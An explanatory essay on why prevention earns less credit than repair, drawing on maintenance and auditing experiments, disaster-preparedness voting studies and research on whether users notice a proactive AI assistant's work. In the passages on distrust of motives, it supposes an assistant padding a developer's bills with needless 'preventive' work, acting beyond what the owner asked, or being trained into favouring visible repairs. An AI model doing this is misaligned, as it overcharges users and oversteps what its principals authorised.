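In the experiment, *a* and *b* were both 1, so a student should have acted once the chance of failure passed 25% if a breakdown cost 4, or 10% if it cost 10. The students adjusted far less than they should have, and tended to act too early when the loss was small and too late when it was large. Machine maintenance researchers and practitioners behaved much the same way. People can therefore neglect serious dangers even without an ungrateful boss, and for small dangers the usual mistake may be too much prevention.

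### When a careful check finds nothing

A direct test of the saying would compare how evaluators rate an employee who prevented a breakdown and one who repaired a breakdown. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. The closest work is on auditors, who check companies' accounts. An auditor who sees something odd should investigate, but most oddities have innocent explanations, and investigating them takes time and can annoy the client.

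In an experiment published in 2016 by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart, supervisors gave good evaluations to auditors who investigated and found an error in the accounts, and significantly lower ones to auditors who had equally good reason to investigate but found nothing. According to a summary by the International Federation of Accountants, this happened even when the supervisor had approved the investigation and knew about it as it went along. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* reports a replication of this pattern and a failed attempt to reduce it.

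The gap in ratings doesn't show whether supervisors punish auditors who find nothing or reward those who find something. A gap between 8 and 6 could be a bonus added to a normal 6 or a deduction from a normal 8. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues separated the decision to investigate, the result and the extra cost in two experiments with practicing auditors. They found a reward for discovering an error but no penalty for finding nothing, even when the investigation went over budget.

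That is better news for careful auditors, but it may not help their careers much. Audit firms rank employees at the same level against each other when deciding raises and promotions. A bonus for an auditor who finds an error therefore lowers the rank of a careful auditor who finds none, even if nobody meant to punish careful work.

An auditor who finds an error can show it to the supervisor, but one who finds nothing has nothing to show, like the assistant at the 55 shops in 100 that would have stayed open anyway. Even at the 45 shops that would have closed without its help, the assistant would need something like the server log to earn the credit an auditor gets for finding an error.

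Companies might try to fix this by rewarding people for careful checks that find nothing. Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer tested this in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*. They told 112 auditors that a justified check the auditors had made earlier had found nothing. They told half that the check had earned them a good evaluation, and the other half a middling one. All the auditors then reviewed accounts that contained a new warning sign. Those with the good evaluation were *less* likely to act on it. They seem to have thought that they had been lucky and should not take the risk again.

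Auditors appear to learn this reaction at work. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes a second experiment in which 36 professionals reacted in the same way, but 52 accounting graduate students followed up more often after a reward. In a third experiment, with 71 accounting students, the increase was larger when they heard that a supervisor consistently supported such checks. Brazel and the other researchers also surveyed 127 audit supervisors, who gave higher ratings for careful work that found nothing if they expected their own bosses to reward them for it. A single award for prevention may therefore do little in a company where everyone knows that the next promotion will go to someone who fixed a problem.

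Safety and reliability staff describe similar frustrations, although the evidence is mostly their own accounts. In the survey *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), 74 people said their organization's idea of safety affected their job, and 64 of them explained how. Of these, 24 described a culture that misunderstood, undervalued or didn't support safety. One complained of always being the last to get the information needed for the work. The survey doesn't show that their employers rewarded repair instead, and at least one respondent described safety as fundamental to the organization's work.

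Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, do almost exactly what the assistant did for the shop. Their routine jobs include replacing certificates, installing updates and testing backups (Nolan, 2020). In *Site Reliability Engineering and the Crisis/Complacency Cycle*, Nolan, an engineer at the messaging company Slack, argues that companies invest in this work after a crisis, cut it when things go well, and then have to rebuild the expertise during the next crisis.

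Nolan's most telling example compares two responses to faults in trading systems. A software bug ruined Knight Capital in 2012, and regulators said the firm should have stopped trading as soon as it knew something was wrong. In 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its systems and did stop trading, and critics complained that the halt had been unnecessary. Nolan is arguing from experience, and two cases chosen to make a point can't show how common this reaction is.

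Nolan accepts that engineers can't count the incidents they prevent, and suggests showing the preventive work itself. Engineers can set targets for routine jobs and publish whether they meet them, or deliberately cause failures in a test to see how well a service handles them. A chart of completed renewals shows that somebody did the work, but not that the shop needed it. Estimating the harm averted requires other methods.

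### Deciding how much initiative to allow

The delay in Repenning and Sterman's model also applies to an owner deciding what an assistant may do unasked. Suppose the assistant's checks on the server add $10 a month to the bill, and a certificate lasts three months. The owner tells the assistant to stick to its instructions, and the bill drops at once. By the next expiry date, the owner has saved $30 and faces a 45% chance of losing $4,000, an average loss of $1,800. In the other 55% of cases, nothing happens, and the owner has more reason to think the checks were a waste of money.

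Speed can mislead the owner just as the six extra hours misled the managers. If the owner tells an assistant to hurry and it finishes a job six minutes sooner, the owner can't tell from the finished form field how many of those minutes it saved by skipping checks.

The vicious circle is probably weaker for an assistant than for a factory, where mechanics are limited and every repair takes someone away from maintenance. An assistant can usually renew a certificate and add a form field on the same afternoon, for a somewhat higher bill. The owner's attention is harder to expand. Someone dealing with a closed shop has little time to read an assistant's reports or think about which parts of the server it should be able to access.

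Owners may also undervalue unasked help that they do notice. *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers* tracked the help that managers gave colleagues over ten days. The management researcher Russell Johnson told the NZ Herald that help nobody had requested earned less gratitude than help on request. The study wasn't about prevention, and it relied on the helpers' reports of how people responded. The managers also felt less sociable and engaged the day after they helped unasked, but that doesn't give an assistant a reason to hold back.

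An assistant seeks no promotion, so the explanation based on careers does not fully apply to it. A mechanic who learns that only rescues count may put less effort into maintenance, and an auditor may stop checking after a lucky reward, but there is little reason to expect an assistant to do either for the sake of a career. Preferring rescuers can still do harm when nobody is ambitious. An owner who tries two assistants may keep the one that got the shop back online in ten minutes and drop the one that had no outages. If many owners chose this way, or if developers trained new assistants on such owners' ratings, later assistants could become better at visible repairs than at prevention. None of the studies of factories or auditors tested this.

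The Lima refinery could show that its maintenance worked because it had started with hundreds of pump failures a year, but a shop that has never had an outage has no earlier failures to compare against. A developer with thousands of customers might have a baseline if it had counted their outages before the assistant arrived. Even then, Du Pont's experience suggests that a company may respond to fewer failures by cutting the work that reduced them. An owner who hasn't had an outage for a year could easily decide that the assistant no longer needs access to the server. That would be reasonable if somebody had repaired the automatic renewal in the meantime, so the owner should check that first.

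## Whether people undervalue prevention or never hear of it

An owner who takes away an assistant's access to the server may have heard what the assistant prevented and not valued the prevention much, or may never have heard about it. Telling people what an assistant prevented can help only if they would value prevention but haven't heard about it.

The best measurements come from elections, because governments record what they spend on preventing disasters and on cleaning up afterwards, and voters then decide whether to re-elect the officials who spent the money.

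### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for the 3,141 counties of the United States, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report results by county. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, as relief, and money spent beforehand, such as funding for flood control or firefighter training, as preparedness.

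They estimated how spending in the three years before an election changed a county's vote for the president's party. In simplified form:

vote share = county's usual level + national swing + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

The first two terms keep a county's long-standing loyalties or a bad year for the whole country from distorting the result. Spending enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so each extra dollar counts slightly less than the one before.

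The estimate for relief, *b*, was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, and one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness, *c*, was −0.136, which was not significantly different from zero. Its margin of error allows for a reward at most about 15% as large as the estimate for relief.

Voters did not reward preparedness spending even though it worked. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in this spending reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending prevented $49.4 million in damage, or about $7 for every dollar. Including later years, and allowing for interest and wear, they estimated that each dollar was worth about $15. This is an average, and the next project might be worth less if governments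 do the most urgent ones first. But the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, so it probably still had good projects to fund.

### Five explanations for the missing votes

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". The votes show that voters didn't reward preparedness, but not why. The article lists five possible reasons, and Healy and Malhotra could test some of them.

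| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer money of their own to things everyone shares | Separate relief paid to individuals from relief that benefits a whole area | Only payments to individuals earned votes |
| People don't see preparedness, and journalists rarely cover it | Look for a reward for the largest projects | No sign of one; no data on news coverage |
| The benefit arrives when somebody else is president | Count only projects begun and finished within one term | Still no reward |
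| Voters are shortsighted | Count only spending in the year before the election | Much the same results as over three years |
| Voters can't see what would have happened without the preparation | None | Unknown |

The test for shortsightedness is weaker than it looks because it measures whether voters forget older spending, not whether they care little about future benefits.

The reason closest to the shop owner's case is that people can't see what would have happened otherwise. Someone who receives a relief check knows what it is worth, but someone who lives behind a new levee can know all about it and still have no idea how bad the last flood would have been without it. This is plausible but may not explain everything. Relief that benefits a whole town, such as clearing debris after a storm, also earned no detectable votes, even though anyone can picture the street with the debris still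 in it. Perhaps voters reward little besides money they receive themselves, whether or not they can see the alternative.

If so, voters might reward preparedness spending that clearly benefited one person. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

Healy and Malhotra did find a hint that visible preparedness can win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Democrats held the presidency at the time, and the change in their vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part. Those counties may have differed from others in ways that the study couldn't control for.

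### How a rational voter could punish prevention

All five explanations assume that voters would reward good prevention if they saw it, understood it and cared about it. But in Gailmard and Patty's mathematical model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), voters are fully rational and know how much the government spends on prevention, yet they would vote against a politician who spent more.

In the model in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023), politicians know their own motives and know more than voters about how much prevention is needed. Some politicians are corrupt, meaning they can profit personally from prevention spending. Voters can see the spending, any disaster that follows and the relief afterwards, but not how likely the disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. The politician in office first decides how much to spend on prevention. If a disaster then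 strikes, relief follows. Finally, voters decide whether to re-elect the politician.

An example with invented figures shows why prevention can lose a politician votes. Suppose 20 politicians in 100 are corrupt, and flood risk justifies new levees in half of all terms. Honest politicians build levees only when they are needed, while corrupt ones always build them. In an average term, 40 honest politicians and 20 corrupt ones build levees. A voter who sees new levees should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is corrupt from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60). An unknown challenger is only 20% likely to be corrupt, so the voter does better to switch, even though most of the levees were needed.

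The weather afterwards also affects the voter's judgment. Suppose a serious flood comes in 40% of terms when the danger is real and in 5% when it isn't.

| What the voter has seen | Chance that the politician is corrupt |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| New levees | 33% |
| New levees, then no flood | 39% |
| New levees, then a flood | 22% |

If no flood comes during the term of a politician who built levees, the levees look more like a waste of money and the politician looks worse. A flood almost restores the politician's reputation, because it suggests that the danger was real.

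Honest politicians who want to stay in office will expect this and may stop building levees even when people need them. Nearly everyone who still builds is then corrupt, so the voters' suspicion becomes accurate. Corrupt politicians who want another term may stop building too. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. In the one Gailmard and Patty describe, voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them at very high rates anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more. Voters can't escape this by promising to reward prevention, because corrupt politicians would be the first to accept the offer.

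The model proves only that this could happen. Voters could fail to vote for prevention without being indifferent, ignorant or mistaken. *Learning about Voter Rationality* makes a related point about disasters themselves. No president causes droughts, but a drought changes what voters can learn about the president, and that alone can rationally change their votes.

### A test in Malawi

To find out why the rewards were missing, Hartmann ran an experiment in 2018 in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each of the 810 participants compared six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament whose district had just flooded, and chose one from each pair. Hartmann randomly varied the descriptions of the candidates, including whether they had put a lot of work into a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage. The descriptions also covered relief work, donations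 to the village, visits to the disaster site and convictions for corruption or vote buying.

Going to meetings about relief earned candidates more support than working on a preparedness plan. But when participants read that a plan had limited the damage, the plan earned about as much support as donating money to the village. Hartmann concludes that people value prevention that works but don't expect the effort to succeed. This comes closest to testing the unseen counterfactual, because participants learned something a real flood victim can't observe, that the damage would have been worse without the plan. Participants who happened to see more hard-working candidates with successful plans also seemed to give more weight to the work itself, though Hartmann calls this evidence only suggestive.

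If participants gave little credit for work on a plan because they suspected corruption, the credit should have depended on the candidate's record of convictions. Hartmann found no significant sign that it did. However, participants knew about each candidate's convictions and knew that a flood had occurred, the two things that voters in Gailmard and Patty's model don't know. The result is good evidence that people discount preparedness for some reason besides suspicion of corruption, but much weaker evidence of how they react when they have to guess at a politician's motives.

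### What people prefer when somebody asks them

The public appears to value prevention much more in surveys than in election results. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% said the government should put preventing disasters first and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, again found a strong preference for prevention, although support for spending more on it had dropped by 6.6 points.

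People may tell an interviewer what they think they should say, so Gilens and colleagues checked whether the preference for prevention was real. Before the survey mentioned prevention or relief, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who read only arguments for prevention, and 0.72 among those who also read arguments for relief.

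They also tested whether a politician would benefit. Participants imagined a governor running for re-election who had increased spending on prevention, or on relief, and had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. The comparison was a governor who had avoided the tax increase and cuts by refusing to spend more. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and by 1.5 with relief.

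Americans rewarded prevention more than relief, while Malawians rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness. The wording may partly explain this odd difference. The American survey defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending will work. The Malawians read only that a candidate had worked hard on a plan, and had to judge the value of that work themselves.

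Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, made the choice harder by asking 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median participant gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as a slight preference for relief, while Gilens and colleagues interpret it as strong support for preparedness. Gilens and colleagues have the better case on whether voters want more preparedness than they get, because by Healy and Malhotra's figures it received only about 6% of federal spending on the two.

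Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether people undervalue preparedness because they don't know how well it works. They told a randomly chosen third of the participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who weren't told this gave preparedness $44.4 million on average, and those who were told gave $5.25 million more. The increase was modest, and the informed group still gave about half the money to relief. They may have doubted the figure or felt that a government owes help to disaster victims regardless of what else the money could do.

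In a second experiment, participants rated their support for a dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. When the price fell from $14 million to $2 million, support rose only from about 63 to 68 out of 100. People who had lived through disasters supported preparedness no more than people who hadn't. More patient people supported it somewhat more, which suggests that shortsightedness plays some small part.

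People can misjudge the price of prevention as well as its benefits. In an experiment with real payoffs, *Preferences for Prevention* (Andrews and Ryan, 2022) found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions.

### Votes against surveys

Votes are a form of credit that matters to politicians, who lose office if they get too few. But a county's vote for president depends on many things, and the totals don't show whether voters knew who had paid for the levee. A survey can isolate prevention, but only by describing it to respondents, which gives them information that voters may lack. The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible, because someone can sincerely prefer prevention and still not vote for it if nobody has told them which politician provided it.

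Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation, noting that news coverage of disasters concentrates on the current damage. Politicians may also say little about prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes about preparedness than about relief. Legislators also tend to think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee. Voters then don't hear about the levee and don't reward it, so the politician sees no reason to think differently.

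State ballot measures come closest to showing how informed people vote on prevention, because the measure describes the prevention and voters decide on nothing else. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures solely about preparing for natural disasters that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly behind, so it seems about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes. California voters passed a $4.1 billion bond for flood control in 2006, a year after Katrina, although experts had been warning about the levees before the hurricane. Still, 67% of voters in Los Angeles County supported the bond even though most of the money was for levees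 elsewhere, which is hard to explain if people only reward benefits that go to them personally.

Of the possible explanations, indifference to prevention now looks the weakest, because it fits the presidential votes but conflicts with the surveys and the ballot measures. A lack of information fits all three, but no one has shown it directly, for example by comparing counties where the local news covered a levee with counties where it didn't. Hartmann's experiment supports the explanation that people don't see what would have happened without prevention, and the relief figures support a preference for direct payments.

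Distrust of politicians' motives is an elegant explanation for why voters prefer relief to prevention, but it has little evidence so far. When Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, people found it less persuasive than several other reasons. But judging a general argument about corruption is different from wondering about a particular politician who has just spent a lot of money. Even Short, who thinks politicians should be bolder about prevention, attaches conditions. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties back the project and officials explain why people need it. Each of those conditions would also give voters less reason to suspect the politician's motives.

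### From voters to a single user

None of this research involved software, so applying it to an assistant requires judgment. Some of the explanations don't carry over. The shop owner gets the whole benefit of a renewed certificate, so a preference for private benefits over shared ones should work in the assistant's favor. The owner also gets that benefit on Saturday, so the explanation that prevention's benefits arrive years later, under another president, doesn't apply either.

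An owner doesn't hear about a silent fix, but the assistant can correct that with a message, which is easier than informing millions of voters. The surveys suggest that many owners would be glad of the renewal if they knew about it. The Malawi experiment suggests that they would want to know that it worked, not only that the assistant had done something. The message may have only a modest effect, since Bechtel and Mannino found that a dramatic example changed people's spending by only about five percentage points. An owner who has already suffered an outage may not be any more receptive.

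Distrust of motives is the part of the election research most likely to apply, even though the evidence for it among voters is thin, because the owner's position is so similar to that of the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model. The assistant has looked at the server, so it has more information than the owner about whether the certificate was in danger. If the developer charges by the minute, it profits from every extra job and could inflate its bills by having the assistant "prevent" something on every visit. An owner who finds $10 on the bill for certificate work that nobody requested has good reason to be suspicious, even if this renewal was necessary, and the quiet Saturday that follows doesn't show that it was.

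This can happen even if the assistant has no motives of its own, as long as the developer earns more when the assistant does more, or training has left the assistant with a habit of doing too much. If owners give bad ratings to all unasked work because some of it is padding, training on those ratings could also teach assistants to leave expiring certificates alone, much as honest politicians in the model stop building levees.

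The suspicion depends on who pays for the extra work. With a flat monthly fee, the developer does, so an unasked renewal is, if anything, a sign of good faith. The owner might be more suspicious of the message reporting the renewal than of the renewal itself, since people can be wary of anyone who advertises their own good deeds.

An owner also has more reason than a voter to look into preventive work, and more control over it. A voter casts one vote among millions and so has little reason to spend an evening reading about levees, while an owner who stands to lose $4,000 has good reason to spend five minutes reading a server log. The owner can also decide in advance which fixes the assistant may make and how much they may cost. If the owner has agreed to free certificate renewals, the developer can't profit from an unnecessary one, so the owner has much less cause to be suspicious of it.

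## What users notice of a proactive assistant's work

People who work with AI agents often read little of what the agents do. A limited search found no study that measured how often people notice that an AI system has prevented a harm. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers planted mistakes in an agent's work and counted how many people found them.

### Faults in code that seems to work

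In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two, it had a silent fault, which the check missed, so the code appeared to work. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

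Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the fault. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners 17%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

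A silent fix is like a silent fault in that the product looks normal to anyone who only checks whether it works. But the 39% is a rough guide at best. One reason to expect owners to notice less is that these participants were responsible for the code and knew it might be wrong, while an owner who asked for a form field has no reason to look for a new certificate. Owners might notice more, though, because a fix leaves something behind, such as a line in a log, while a fault can be a missing step, and people are generally worse at noticing what is missing.

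An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for large differences in task difficulty, though only six people contributed to the second figure. If the pattern holds, an owner who has just had an outage would check the assistant's next job closely and then relax again.

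The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One of them checked little of an agent's work unless the result wasn't working, so a fix that successfully prevented a problem would give that person no reason to look.

### How much of an agent's work people read

For *Beyond the Prompt* (March 2026), Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen recorded the screens of ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. Depending on the group, developers spent about 1% to 8% of the session viewing code, and the highest figure was mostly due to one person. Sessions lasted up to two hours and 15 minutes, so 1% is at most about 80 seconds.

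One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, and admitted that they "didn't really look at any files". If the agent had also closed a security hole, this developer would probably not have known unless the agent mentioned it.

Developers can also follow what an agent does without reading much code. Four developers passed most of the tests and explained their solutions well after spending only 1.5% of their time in the code. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work, and they checked the running application more than the other groups did. Qiao and colleagues counted reading the agent's replies and reviewing its proposed changes as separate activities, so a developer who rarely opened the code may still have read those. The study had only ten developers, so its figures can't establish what is typical. An owner could see an assistant renew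 a certificate in the same way, but only by watching while it works.

People can also see an agent's work without recognizing it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes users who lost track because an agent chose tools they didn't know. One asked for presentation slides and was surprised to get them in HTML, the language of web pages. Similarly, a shop owner might watch the assistant type a renewal command and assume it had something to do with the form.

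People look more closely at an assistant's work when checking code is their whole job. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labelled as AI-written, cites earlier research in which developers who knew that Copilot had written some code searched it harder. A large company might assign a reviewer to every change an agent makes, but the owner of a small shop is unlikely to have one.

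A better display can help people who have less time. *Rasoi* (2026) tested a tool that draws how an agent's edit has changed the structure of a program. The tool helped developers notice changes that reached further than they had expected. One developer, who had asked an agent to split a program into modules, saw from the diagram that no new parts had appeared. The edit had broken the program. The developer noticed the missing parts because they expected to see them. An owner who has never heard of the expiry date wouldn't know to look for it, though a similar diagram might at least show that the assistant had changed something besides the form.

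Many people don't open the evidence even when it is one click away. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested a tool that explains possible security flaws in code. Only 6 of 16 participants opened the optional detailed explanation, while 12 opened the short notes attached to individual steps. The tool was explaining flaws, not an agent's own actions, but the result suggests that an assistant should quote the relevant log line in its message instead of putting it behind a link.

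An owner who does find an unexplained renewal may not be pleased. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways work with agents goes wrong, lists both users being unable to tell what an agent has already done and agents doing more than the user asked. The renewal counts as the second kind of failure, even if it saved the shop.

### What people like, ignore and remember

Several studies have tested how people respond to help they didn't request. Most of this help came as suggestions, which are closer to the warning in the shop example than to the fix.

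In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote programs for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and for 20 minutes with an assistant that also made suggestions unprompted. Each student got one of three versions of the proactive assistant at random. Students passed 12% to 18% more test cases with the proactive assistant than with the ordinary chatbot, depending on the version.

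The students' opinions of the versions differed much more than the results did. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions; 90% of users preferred one of these to the chatbot, and 80% preferred the other. The third version waited only five seconds and showed more suggestions at a time, and 47% preferred it. Yet the gain in test cases passed was about 12% with both this version and the one that 80% preferred. The groups were small and the benefit was extra work done, not harm avoided, but the result shows that users' ratings can be a poor guide to how much an assistant helped them.

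Students valued prevention when they could see it. They liked catching errors early, before they had to rewrite more of the program, and hearing about problems they hadn't known to ask about. One student even wanted the assistant to say when everything was fine. Of the 69 suggestions that students formally accepted, only one explained existing code, while 18 concerned errors that had not yet caused a visible failure. Students could look at each of these errors before deciding whether to accept the suggestion, which an owner who learns of a renewal afterwards cannot do.

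Users are less aware of what an assistant does when it doesn't show where it is acting. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students tried three versions of a programming assistant, then rated from 1 to 7 how aware they had been of its actions and how disruptive it was.

| Version of the assistant | Awareness of its actions | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only when asked | 6.56 | 1.56 |
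| Acts unasked, with nothing to show where it is working | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Acts unasked, with a visible cursor and status messages | 5.44 | 3.78 |

The drop in awareness from the first version to the second was statistically significant. The visible cursor seems to have helped, but with 18 students the improvement could be due to chance. The ratings may also be too high, because students could only rate their awareness of actions they knew about. Nobody tested whether they could list what the assistant had changed.

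The two proactive versions acted unasked 398 times. Students used 53% of these actions and found 12% disruptive. They didn't respond to the other 35%, either because they ignored the action or never noticed it. The figures don't separate these two cases, but the difference matters a great deal for crediting the assistant, because someone who ignores an offer has at least had a chance to judge it.

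The longest of the three studies took place outside the laboratory. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked 16 employees of a large software company to use AI writing partners for a week. The employees set up the partners themselves, for example to point out claims that lacked evidence. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Participants ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags and liked being able to ignore them. They rated the help 8.1 out of 10 on average.

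A fading tag suits a suggestion that will soon be out of date. It would be a bad way to report a problem the assistant had prevented, because if owners behaved like these writers, more than half would never read the tag.

Participants best remembered unexpected ideas. One recalled a suggestion that linked a database to a memory leak, a fault in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory. The participant said the suggestion "became like a kind of my idea". Assistants can therefore lose credit even for help that people notice and like, because people come to think of it as their own idea.

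Participants also valued being told that they were drifting from their goal or had presented only one side of an argument. These reminders come close to preventing problems, since the finished text would have been worse without them. But the writers could check the assistant's claim against their drafts, which isn't possible with the renewed certificate because nothing visibly went wrong.

### How proactive help affects people's view of themselves

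Noticing an assistant's help may make people feel worse about their own part in the work. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people four videos of an office meeting in which a talking AI device assisted the team lead. The device's advice was either good or poor, and the device either waited until somebody addressed it or kept volunteering advice. In one video, the lead asked about vacation plans and the device recommended a shared calendar unasked. Half the participants answered questions as if they were the lead, and half as team members judging the lead.

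Among those who imagined being the lead, belief in their own ability averaged 5.79 out of 7 when a competent device waited to be asked and 4.21 when it volunteered advice. Their score on a standard measure of how motivating the job is, which has a maximum of 125, fell from 50 to 22. Team members also thought the lead's job became less motivating, and their score fell from 41 to 18. When the device gave poor advice, volunteering it lowered the motivation score much less, from 46 to 44 for leads and from 48 to 41 for team members.

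Participants imagined themselves in someone else's meeting, where the device interrupted in front of colleagues and didn't prevent any harm. A private message about a certificate should be less embarrassing, but it would still tell the owner that they had missed something that was about to go wrong. A professional web developer might mind that more than a shop owner who never thought of certificates as part of the job. A silent fix spares people this discomfort, so telling users about prevention could have a drawback as well as a benefit.

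### What the benchmarks score

Developers would depend less on users' impressions if they could test an assistant's preventive work directly. They compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with proactive help, but neither has a score for harm avoided.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reply meets a need the user has implied but not stated. In one example, the user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the car the next day. A proactive reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that whatever the user needs first comes out first, instead of just wishing the user a safe drive. One language model writes the marking criteria for each test before the model under test replies, and another marks the reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. There are 624 tests in 198 conversations.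 Models did worst when the user had already said the task was complete, and the best of the 16 models passed only 37% of those tests.

Some of the tests involve risks. In one, a user planning a street project mentions that a coordinator is away this week, and a reply can pass the test by pointing out how this might affect the schedule. The benchmark doesn't simulate what happens to the project after the reply, so a warning that would have saved the schedule gets the same mark as an unnecessary one.

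Harfi and colleagues also had people compare ordinary replies with replies that the same model wrote after seeing the marking criteria. People preferred the more proactive reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. This is good evidence that people want such help, but the raters could tell what the ordinary reply had left out because they saw both, whereas a real user sees only one.

The second benchmark lets an assistant act. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built 143 scenarios on a simulated phone, with a language model playing the user. The assistant watches what the user does and which messages arrive, and may then propose a plan. If the simulated user accepts, the assistant carries it out. The two main scores are:

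acceptance rate = proposals accepted ÷ proposals made

success rate = user's goals achieved ÷ all the user's goals

The best of the seven models tested had a success rate of about 42%, though newer models have since overtaken all seven. If a goal happens to involve avoiding harm, such as moving an appointment that clashes with another, it counts the same as adding soap to a shopping list. The benchmark can't test silent fixes because the assistant has to ask before it acts. Nathani and colleagues chose this design to keep the user in control.

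An acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose two assistants each make ten proposals to a shop owner. The first offers ten small conveniences worth $5 each, and the owner accepts eight. The second offers nine such conveniences and one certificate renewal, and the owner accepts the renewal and four of the others.

| | Acceptance rate | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 80% | $40 |
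| Second assistant | 50% | $1,820 |

Renewing the certificate is worth $1,800 on average, because it has a 45% chance of preventing a $4,000 outage. If the owner rejected the renewal, the second assistant's acceptance rate would drop to 40%, and the rejection would count the same in the score as a rejected offer to tidy up a menu. The owner could easily reject it, since the simulated user accepts a plan only if it seems to serve a goal, and a real owner may not know that keeping a certificate valid is one of their goals.

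An acceptance rate also leaves out dangers the assistant never mentioned and suggestions that helped without being accepted. An owner might reject the assistant's offer to renew a certificate and then renew it personally. Chen and colleagues point out that suggestions with a low acceptance rate can still help people indirectly. In one kind of task in their study, 13% of students wrote tests for their own code when using the chatbot, compared with 33% when using the proactive assistants.

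### What drivers can see that shop owners can't

For many years, cars have had systems that intervene unasked. Automatic emergency braking brakes if its sensors detect that the car is about to hit something ahead and the driver hasn't reacted. A car's computer can record each intervention, so a manufacturer could count them just as an assistant's developer can count renewals.

A driver is very likely to notice a hard emergency stop, because the car jolts and the vehicle it nearly hit is still in front of the windshield. Electronic stability control is easier to miss. It brakes individual wheels to stop a skid from developing, and usually flashes a small light on the dashboard. A driver who is busy steering may not see the light, or may not know what it means, and may leave the bend thinking the road wasn't very slippery.

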